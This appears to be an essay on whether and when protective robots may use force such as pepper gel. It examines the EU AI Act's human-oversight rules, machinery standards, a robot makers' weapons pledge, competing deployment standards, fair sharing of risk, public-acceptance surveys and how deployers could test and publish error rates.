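The most relevant proposal for protective robots is the ICRC's (2026) call for a binding ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. The ban would cover a military robot that sprays people by itself, but it might not cover the one in the car park, because the treaty talks concern the law of armed conflict. The Chemical Weapons Convention already prohibits chemical irritants as a method of warfare but allows them for law enforcement, so even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons could leave police and private owners free to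 use machines that armies could not.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union has come closest to a general legal duty of human oversight. Under Article 14 of its AI Act, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The overseer must also remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, whoever uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support.

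An owner would find it hard to meet these duties with a guard who sees a still picture for three seconds. But the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, nor does it generally require evidence that the overseer catches a given share of mistakes. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to confirm that a man has a knife before a robot sprays him, for example. The Act is stricter about some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it, with certain exceptions for the authorities.

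It is doubtful whether the article would apply to the car park robot. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes several kinds of police work, remote biometric identification and emotion recognition, but it doesn't obviously include a landlord's camera that looks only for knives and raised arms. If the maker added software that judged whether a man looked angry, the robot would probably count as high-risk, even though that software might be its least dangerous part.

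AI can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product. A sensor that stops the robot from running over a child's foot is the kind of component lawmakers had in mind. It is less clear whether software that chooses whom to spray counts, even though its mistakes would be worse. The Act exempts systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but an ordinary security company can't rely on that exemption.

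None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

### Machine safety standards

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It covers hazards such as crushing, electric shock and loss of control, and includes rules for machines that move on their own. Where relevant, a supervisor must be able to receive information from such a machine remotely, and to stop it, start it or bring it to a safe position. Manufacturers must also protect the controls against tampering.

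The regulation is useful for unarmed patrol robots but fits armed ones badly. It excludes weapons and machinery specially designed for the military or police, so a maker could argue that it doesn't cover a robot with a built-in spray. Even if the regulation does apply, it is meant to stop machines from hurting people, whereas the spray is designed to hurt someone. An inspector can check that the valve doesn't leak and that the emergency stop works, but the regulation sets no limit on how often the robot may spray the wrong person.

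Bringing a robot to a safe position is also harder when it is shielding someone, because stopping could expose that person to the attacker. The robot's maker would have to show which behaviour is safe in each situation and could not rely on a general rule about stopping.

ISO 13482, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for personal-care robots, has similar gaps. The 2014 edition covers robots that fetch things, help people move, or carry people, and it deals with hazards such as collisions, falls and battery fires. It excludes robots that fly, including school drones, robots that travel faster than 20 kilometres an hour, and robots for military or "public force" use. It would only partly cover a care robot that defends its patient, because it can guide the design of the robot's arms and wheels but gives no criteria for spraying an intruder. The standard is also voluntary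 unless a law or contract requires it. A buyer who sees "ISO 13482" in a brochure should ask whether the tests included the weapon.

### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022, six companies promised in an open letter not to add weapons to their general-purpose robots and not to help others do so. They were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree. They also promised to review, where possible, how customers planned to use the robots, and to look for technical features that would make weapons harder to add. They said they feared that armed versions would harm people and make the public distrust the unarmed ones.

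The promise can have a practical effect if a company refuses to repair or update a robot that someone has armed. A landlord who taped a gel canister to one of Boston Dynamics' four-legged robots could lose the support he needs to keep it running. But even with such a promise, a company can't control every robot it has sold. In 2024, Chinese state television showed a robot dog carrying a rifle in a military exercise. It appeared to be a Unitree model, and Unitree said it doesn't sell to the army.

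The signatories also said they didn't object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce their laws. Their promise covers versatile robots that customers can adapt to many jobs, but not machines that other companies design from the start to spray attackers. A customer can still buy a patrol robot with pepper gel from a company that never signed.

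## What should be shown before a protective robot is deployed?

Where the car park's owner may legally put gel on his robot, the law rarely specifies how well the robot must perform before he switches it on. Views on when such a robot should be deployed range from "never" to "whenever it does better than a person". People disagree partly about values, but each view also depends on facts that somebody could check.

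### Four standards

Some people think that no robot should use force against a person. Asaro opposes designing robots for violence, and the Policing Project wants police robots kept from using force for now. On this view, the power to hurt people from a safe distance is dangerous in the hands of institutions that already use too much force and seldom answer for it. Officers may find it easier to hurt a figure on a screen than a person in front of them. Weapons can also misfire, and criminals can hack the robot. A robot with a siren, a camera and a way to call for help would provide much of the protection without these dangers. Force is also easier to rule out before robots start using it. Simpson and Müller, who argue against a ban on military robots, agree that people find it easier to forgo a gain than to give up something they have come to rely on.

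Under this standard, the robot in the car park could sound its siren, light up the scene and call the guard, but perhaps not much more. The Policing Project would also forbid police robots to physically threaten people, touch them without consent or block their way, except for search and rescue or to keep people away from a hazard. A police robot could therefore drive between the woman and a man with a knife only if he counts as a hazard.

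This standard would be harder to defend if armed robots left fewer people injured, including bystanders, than unarmed ones did, and their owners didn't start using force more often. That evidence wouldn't persuade someone who thinks a machine's decision to hurt a person violates dignity, but this objection doesn't apply to a robot that a guard steers.

Others would allow force if a human approves every use. Brehm comes close to this for all force outside war. A person may notice an exception that nobody listed in advance, and can be asked why this particular man should be hurt. The robot in the car park could find the man, aim and wait for the guard. The standard would look much weaker if guards in realistic trials approved most of the mistakes that testers planted, since their approval would then protect hardly anyone. It would also look weaker if approval usually came after the first stab,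 though its defenders could reply that sparing innocent people justifies the delay.

Supervised autonomy within operating limits suits people who think that attacks often happen too fast for a person to approve the robot's response. They can argue that the important judgements are better made in advance, by people with weeks to think, and that a supervisor can still stop a mistake. For example, the robot might be allowed to spray without approval during the two minutes after somebody presses the panic button, but only at a person holding a weapon and only while a guard is watching. Ric Simmons, a law professor whose work Cooney and colleagues summarise, expects something similar for police robots. He thinks they could perhaps use non-deadly force under strict management but should never use deadly force. The evidence to look for is mistakes inside the limits, vetoes that come too late, and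 owners who loosen the limits after deployment.

The most permissive standard allows autonomy wherever the robot does better than people. Arkin argues for military robots because fewer people could die if they were used. If a robot would hurt fewer people than a guard, insisting on the guard means accepting extra injuries, and the people injured can fairly ask what they got in return. Under this standard, the robot may spray by itself as soon as good trials show that it does better. Trials would count against allowing this if the robot did worse, or if it did better on average only by making things worse for some group. Before running such a trial, someone has to decide which people the robot must outperform.

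### Better than whom?

A robot soldier can be compared with the human soldier it replaces, but a patrol robot in an empty car park may replace nobody, so there may be no obvious human to compare it with.

Comparing a protective robot with a police officer mixes up speed and judgement. An officer can question people and notice a torn bag, but usually arrives minutes after the attack. A robot that sprays within two seconds may stop more attacks because it is already there, even if it misreads people far more often. To compare their judgement, testers would have to show an officer and the robot the same scene at the same moment.

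A bystander is at least present, but may freeze or pull the wrong person away. Cooney and colleagues suggest that bystanders may feel less obliged to help when a large robot is nearby, whether or not it can stop an attack, and that victims may be slower to run if they expect it to protect them. The robot's owner therefore can't assume that everyone would have behaved the same way without it.

If the robot is compared with a case where nobody else would have come, every attack it stops counts as a gain and every rescuer it sprays in the eyes counts as an added harm. This comparison therefore makes the robot's rescues look as good as possible and its mistakes look as bad as possible.

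The table gives invented results for the same 100 attacks, along with everything else that happens at those sites over the same period.

| Who or what responds | Attacks stopped | Innocent people the responder injures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Police called to the scene | 10 | 1 |
| Bystander | 15 | 1 |
| Robot with a siren and barriers | 35 | 0 |
| Robot that also sprays gel by itself | 60 | 40 |

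A seller could truthfully say that the gel robot stops four times as many attacks as a bystander. But the owner could buy the same robot without gel. Compared with that, the gel stops 25 more attacks and injures 40 more innocent people. Some people would accept this if the attacks were stabbings and the gel wore off within the hour, and hardly anyone would if most of the attacks were shoves. The comparison that matters is with the best thing the owner could otherwise do with the money, which might be an unarmed robot, better lighting or a guard on foot. (Cummings's proposal to certify machines that make fewer mistakes than humans needs the same choice.)

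Cooney and colleagues mention two versions of the test. The ambitious one is a kind of Turing test for police work, in which the robot must produce ethically better outcomes than humans do. The robot passes the modest one if it prevents some harm that nobody would otherwise have prevented, or if crime falls. They expect the modest goal to be achievable sooner. However, it doesn't count the people the robot hurts by mistake, so the gel robot in the table would pass easily, and so would a robot that injured 400 innocent people.

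### Three conditions for a single use of force

Comparing totals can help decide whether to install a robot, but the robot also needs a rule for the moment when it sees a raised knife. Cooney and colleagues conclude that a robot's defence of a person could be permissible if conditions like these hold:

- An attack is under way or imminent, and nothing short of force would deal with it.
- Using force will probably lead to less harm than doing nothing.
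- There is good reason for confidence in the robot's abilities, both to understand what is happening and to stop the attack.

The condition about harm is weaker than it looks. Let *p* be the chance that the attack is real. Suppose, with invented figures, that a stabbing counts as 100 units of harm and spraying an innocent person as 2, and that the gel stops 80% of stabbings. Leave out the attacker's own pain, since he is liable to it. Then:

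expected harm if the robot waits = 100*p*

expected harm if it sprays = 20*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

Spraying does less harm than not spraying whenever *p* is above about 2.4%. A robot that followed only this condition could spray people when the chance of a real attack was 3%, and 97 of every 100 people it sprayed would then be innocent. The calculation is flawed because it assumes that rescuing one person can make up for hurting innocent others. The lesser-evil justification described earlier required the good to far exceed the harm. If "far exceed" means ten times, the threshold rises to 20%, and the robot could still be wrong four times out of five.

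So most of the protection for innocent people has to come from the condition about confidence, for which Cooney and colleagues give no number. The owner would have to choose one, such as 95%, and tell people what it is. He would also have to check that the software's scores match how often it is right. If it gives 200 scenes a score of 95%, about 190 of them should be real attacks. A high score can still be wrong in a particular case, as at Kenwood High School, where a bag of crisps received a 90% rating.

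It is harder to test whether anything short of force would work. An actor can show whether the robot recognises a knife, but not whether a real attacker would run from its siren, because the actor follows a script. The robot could sometimes find out by trying the siren first, if the delay would not put the person it is protecting in too much danger.

Cooney and colleagues end with a story set in 2044 that combines several safeguards. A self-driving car moves between a woman and a man with a knife, but it is not allowed to use force in that country. A humanoid robot that looks after the building then pushes the man back and holds him. It acts alone for the first few seconds, until police take over by remote control. In that time it decides only to push and grip, which are easier to undo than gel. They say the whole scenario is probably not close.

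### Is the risk fairly shared?

Simpson and Müller reject the idea that fewer deaths are enough to justify a robot. They start from what they call a tolerance level, which is how reliable a system has to be, given its costs, its benefits and who bears the risk of its failures. An engineer doesn't have to build a bridge that could survive any flood, but does have to meet the level that morality requires. For military robots, they set two conditions, and the stricter one applies:

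- Enemy civilians must face a lower risk of unjust death than they would from an army of humans.
- That risk must be as low as the technology allows.

Simpson and Müller imagine a population of 20 million people, each with a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying from some danger, so that 40 can be expected to die. One policy halves everybody's risk, leaving 20 deaths. Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. That leaves only 11 deaths, yet it seems wrong, because a million people face five times their old risk so that others can be safer. A policy that removed the risk for half the population and halved it for the rest would also be unequal, but everybody would gain. Simpson and Müller think military robots could be like this last policy, taking the soldiers of the side that owns them out of danger while also making the other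 side's civilians safer than they were.

The civilians face a new danger, which is that a robot might make a mistake. Simpson and Müller compare them to villagers below a new dam. The dam might collapse, but the villagers are better off if they are less likely to drown than they were when the river flooded naturally.

Unlike in a war, most people in a car park faced no armed guard before the robot came, so the robot can't reduce the number of people wrongly sprayed. It can pass only as the dam does, by lowering each person's total risk of injury from attacks and mistakes. Suppose office staff and teenagers use the car park in equal numbers, and all the injuries counted are equally serious. The invented figures below are injuries per 100,000 people a year.

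| Group | Attacks, without the robot | Attacks, with the robot | Robot's mistakes | Total with the robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office staff | 10 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Teenagers | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Injuries fall from 14 to 11 overall, but rise from 4 to 5 among the teenagers, because the robot sprays them when they play-fight. The robot therefore fails, even though it prevents more harm than it causes. It would also fail if injuries among the teenagers fell to 3 but a cheap second camera could reduce them to 2, because the owner would not have made the risk as low as he could.

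One objection is that some group will always be worse off if the groups are small enough. A man who has frequent seizures and never walks alone might gain nothing from any robot. The owner can't measure everyone's risk, but he can check the groups whose behaviour the software is likely to misread, including deaf people, wheelchair users and people who work there at night. If he finds that one of these groups would be worse off, he has to fix the problem or leave out the gel.

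A car park operator should also consider the people nearby, because attackers who avoid his car park may go to the one next door, whose users had no say in the decision. Cooney and colleagues also worry that robot owners may come mostly from richer groups, and point out that violent crime in the United States rose after states expanded the right to self-defence. They don't expect unarmed robots to have the same effect as more people using guns, but they want designers and lawmakers to guard against a similar rise.

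### Can bystanders consent?

The owner can't avoid these questions by posting a sign at the entrance saying that an armed robot patrols the car park and that anyone who enters accepts the risk. A tenant who has read the error rates and could just as easily park elsewhere might consent. A cleaner who would lose her job if she stayed away has much less choice. A child, a lost visitor who can't read the language, and a firefighter answering a call don't consent in any useful sense. Even the tenant's consent covers only the robot he was told about, and lapses if the maker changes the software.

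Simpson and Müller note that requiring everyone's consent to every risk would rule out most of ordinary life, since nobody could drive past a pedestrian. They ask instead whether the risk can be justified to each person who bears it. Drivers and pedestrians are often the same people, who accept each other's risks and share the benefits of roads. Simpson and Müller contrast this with a world like that of *The Wind in the Willows*, where only Toads have cars, and the Moles and Badgers, who always walk, face the danger and get none of the benefit.

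A robot that protects only people with parking permits would treat the cleaner like a Mole. If it defended anyone under attack, she would at least benefit too. Before buying the gel, the owner could also ask the people who use the place, including those who work there at night, whether they agree. Their agreement wouldn't bind a visitor, but a strong objection from the people most likely to be sprayed would be a good reason to stop.

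### A pause for research

The Policing Project proposes a moratorium that covers both lethal and less-lethal force. It would bar police from fitting a robot with a weapon for use against a person, or using any robot in a way that is reasonably likely to injure someone. The organisation says that more research is needed, and that weak police oversight and laws that often shield officers from liability make these robots unreasonably risky at present.

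The ban could last until a task force that included community advocates had studied the matter. Its tasks might be to:

- survey the armed robots and drones on sale or in development
- set criteria for assessing their safety, accuracy, accountability and data security
- find out what the public thinks, especially where police are most likely to use them
- identify the safeguards and rules on force that would have to come first
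- study the effects on long-term safety, including threats to humanity's survival
- propose legal changes, such as removing immunity when careless use of a robot injures someone

The organisation argues that without rules, opponents of armed robots get no protection, and supporters risk an accident that turns the public against every police robot, including those that search for survivors in collapsed buildings.

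The main weakness of the proposal is that a task force could complete all six tasks and still disagree about whether police may use the robots. Before it starts, the task force should say which results would justify lifting the ban, for instance that independent trials found no group worse off and that legislators had removed the immunity. Otherwise, supporters and opponents will disagree about whether another study is needed.

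A moratorium also leaves some victims without help if the robots would have saved them. That is a reason to keep it short and pay for the research, but not to skip the research, because nobody yet knows whether the robots would save anyone. The proposal covers only the police, but a city could apply the same pause to the car park's owner, who has less training and even less public oversight.

### What the public accepts

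Cooney and colleagues surveyed people in Japan (299 valid responses) and the United States (249) about robots that defend a victim. Participants watched eight animated videos, each eight seconds long, in random order. In each video, somebody attacked a victim and a defender prevented the attack. The defender was a human, a humanoid robot or a self-driving car. After each video, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I can accept the actions of the defender" from 1 to 7.

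Participants most readily accepted a robot that pushed or disarmed an attacker who was using lethal force. They were least willing to accept the car as a defender or a robot that used lethal force. The car's average rating in Japan was the only one below neutral. Japanese participants preferred a human defender to a robot, while Americans showed no significant preference. Americans were more accepting than Japanese participants of lethal force by the robot, but less accepting of it pushing or disarming a lethal attacker.

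This is encouraging for less-lethal force, but the videos left out most of what worries critics. The defender always picks the right person and succeeds, and no video shows a robot pushing a rescuer or using gel. Participants also saw a push stop a lethal attack, which may be why shooting the attacker seemed unnecessary.

The samples also have problems. The researchers recruited the Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and about two-thirds of them were men. The researchers discarded 58 of the 307 American responses and 5 of the 304 Japanese ones because data were missing or the person had given the same answer throughout. Some people who gave the same answer throughout were probably clicking at random, but the rule would also exclude anyone who sincerely found every defence fully acceptable.

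A 2023 follow-up from the same group, *Trust in Robot Self-Defense*, found that people would prefer a competent, remotely operated robot that tries to help. *Trust in teleoperated and autonomous robots engaging in the defense of others* (Shiomi, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison between remote operation and autonomy to both countries. The preference found in 2023 supports having the guard operate the robot, as long as he can respond quickly enough to be competent. If he needs six seconds and the attack takes three, the robot can't be both remotely operated and competent.

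People's acceptance of a robot also depends on where it works. Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues (2019), in *Trusting Robocop*, showed 200 people a video of an autonomous robot guarding a checkpoint with a strobe light. The participants preferred its use in military settings to its use in public ones. Women rated it as more competent and benevolent than men did, and were more willing to have it at a hospital or on a university campus. A strobe light is much milder than gel, so people would probably rate the car park robot no higher than this one.

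People's trust can also depend on features that have little to do with a robot's accuracy. HDIAC's *Robot Peacekeepers* describes experiments, funded by the US Air Force, in which armed robots approached participants shopping in a virtual market and demanded personal belongings. There were 153 participants in the first year, from the United States, China, Japan and Israel, and 140 in the next two years. They trusted humanlike robots more than mechanical-looking ones. They also trusted robots with pepper spray more than robots with Tasers, though they took longer to decide whether to obey the robots with pepper spray. A maker could therefore raise trust ratings by changing a robot's face, even if the robot made just as many mistakes.

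Opinion on military robots shifts with the benefits people expect. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons. In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), she reports that a majority opposed them, including a majority of military personnel, and that unsure respondents leaned towards caution. Michael Horowitz then asked a version of her question with added scenarios, and found people much more willing to use such weapons when this would protect US troops. Carpenter disputes his reading of the results. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Horowitz calls her survey path-breaking and the starting point for his own.

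His result is unsurprising, but it shows a problem with asking only the people a robot protects. Office staff might approve of the gel because it protects them, while the teenagers would answer differently. A useful survey would tell people how often the robot makes mistakes, then ask them to judge it once as the woman it rescues and once as the friend it sprays.

### How far can acceptance justify deployment?

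Public opinion matters because people should have a say in who may use force on them, a victim may run from a rescuer that frightens her, and a widely hated robot will attract vandals. If most of the people who use the car park reject the gel, the owner should leave it out even if the trials went well.

Widespread rejection is a good reason not to deploy the robot, while widespread approval only removes one reason against it. A majority can accept a risk for itself, but it can't give up a teenager's right not to be sprayed. People may also approve because they wrongly believe the robot hardly ever makes mistakes.

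Simpson and Müller consider whether horror at being killed by a robot might be strong enough to justify not using such robots. Some people pay more for a product to avoid paying tax, and people might similarly prefer a higher risk of death from a human to a lower one from a machine. Simpson and Müller admit that giving up the technology could then be in everyone's interest. But they expect the horror to fade as robots become familiar, much as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines.

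People may get used to protective robots, as they did to self-checkout machines. But they got used to those machines partly because the mistakes are minor and easy to correct, since a shopper who is wrongly charged can call an assistant. People can also get used to things they were right to object to. Fading opposition is some evidence in a robot's favour if the robot has worked well for years, but not if people have merely stopped noticing it.

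### What a deployer could show

The owner can collect a good deal of evidence before the robot hurts anyone. He could start by running it for months with the gel disconnected, while it records each time it would have sprayed. Reviewers then check the video to see what was happening. This tests the robot on the people, lighting and habits of the actual car park, and a mistake wastes only a reviewer's time.

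Showing that a mistake is rare takes many encounters. If the robot makes no mistakes in *n* independent encounters, its highest plausible error rate, at the 95% confidence level, is roughly 3/*n*. So the owner would need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 300,000 to show one below 1 in 100,000. If the robot made a single mistake, he would need about 470,000 encounters to show a rate below 1 in 100,000. The same 50 tenants walking past every night don't count as thousands of independent tests, so the maker should pool results from many sites.

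Real attacks are too rare to test the robot this way, so the owner also needs staged ones. Actors should play attackers, victims who fight back, rescuers, and friends fooling about, and they should respond to what the robot does. The 40 rescues the maker staged in the earlier example were too few, because even 40 without a mistake could not have ruled out an error rate of 7%. The guard should take part under his normal workload, and human guards should face the same scenes without the robot to show whether the robot does better than they do.

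Simulations allow many more trials, but Cooney and colleagues warn that virtual models don't capture everything that can happen to a physical robot. They suggest borrowing from a car industry standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", which covers systems that make mistakes even when nothing has broken. Engineers using it look for dangerous situations that nobody knew about, then make them safe. In the car park, that could mean paying people to think of harmless things that look like a stabbing.

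The owner should publish how many people the robot would wrongly spray in a year, how many attacks it would miss, and what share of the people it sprays would be innocent. A tenant can learn little from a claim like "99.9% accurate". The owner should break the figures down by the groups the robot is most likely to misread, give the number of trials behind each figure, and include mistakes that the guard caught as well as those he let through.

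Neither the maker nor the owner should choose the final test, because both gain from a pass. An independent tester should choose scenarios the maker hasn't seen, try to trick the robot, and publish the result, pass or fail. Simpson and Müller think governments have a duty to license such machines only after thorough testing. They compare the problem to testing the malaria drug mefloquine. One patient's hallucinations don't show that the drug is unacceptable, because that depends on how many other people took it and what happened to them. For the same reason, one dramatic rescue doesn't show that a robot works.

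A test that counts real injuries would be better still, but it would have to be very large. Suppose car parks average one serious assault every five years each, and a researcher puts robots in 100 car parks and leaves another 100 as they are. After a year, there might be 20 assaults in the car parks without robots and 10 in the others. Even if the robots had no effect, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about one time in ten. The researcher would need more sites or more years. A single owner will never have enough attacks to prove that his robot prevents them, and he should say so instead of advertising a year without assaults as a success.

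Before connecting the gel, the owner should therefore publish a stopping rule that states what would make him disconnect it. For mistaken sprayings, he can use the rule suggested earlier, which limits every robot running the same software to alarms after the first mistaken spraying. The stopping rule should also cover failures to act, because a robot that keeps missing staged attacks exposes people to the gel's risks without protecting them. The licensing authority should be able to enforce the stopping rule, since the owner will have paid for the robots by then and will be tempted to call each mistake a special case.

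Testing also has to continue after the robot starts work, even if it goes years without an incident. Cooney and colleagues describe six disaster robots that Japan built after a nuclear accident at Tokai. None was usable when the Fukushima disaster happened about a decade later, because nobody had paid to maintain them. Some were lost or in pieces, and one had been made inoperable for display in a museum. A gel canister that a patrol robot has carried unused for five years could also stop working without anyone noticing, so the permission to carry it should expire unless the robot passes the staged trials again.
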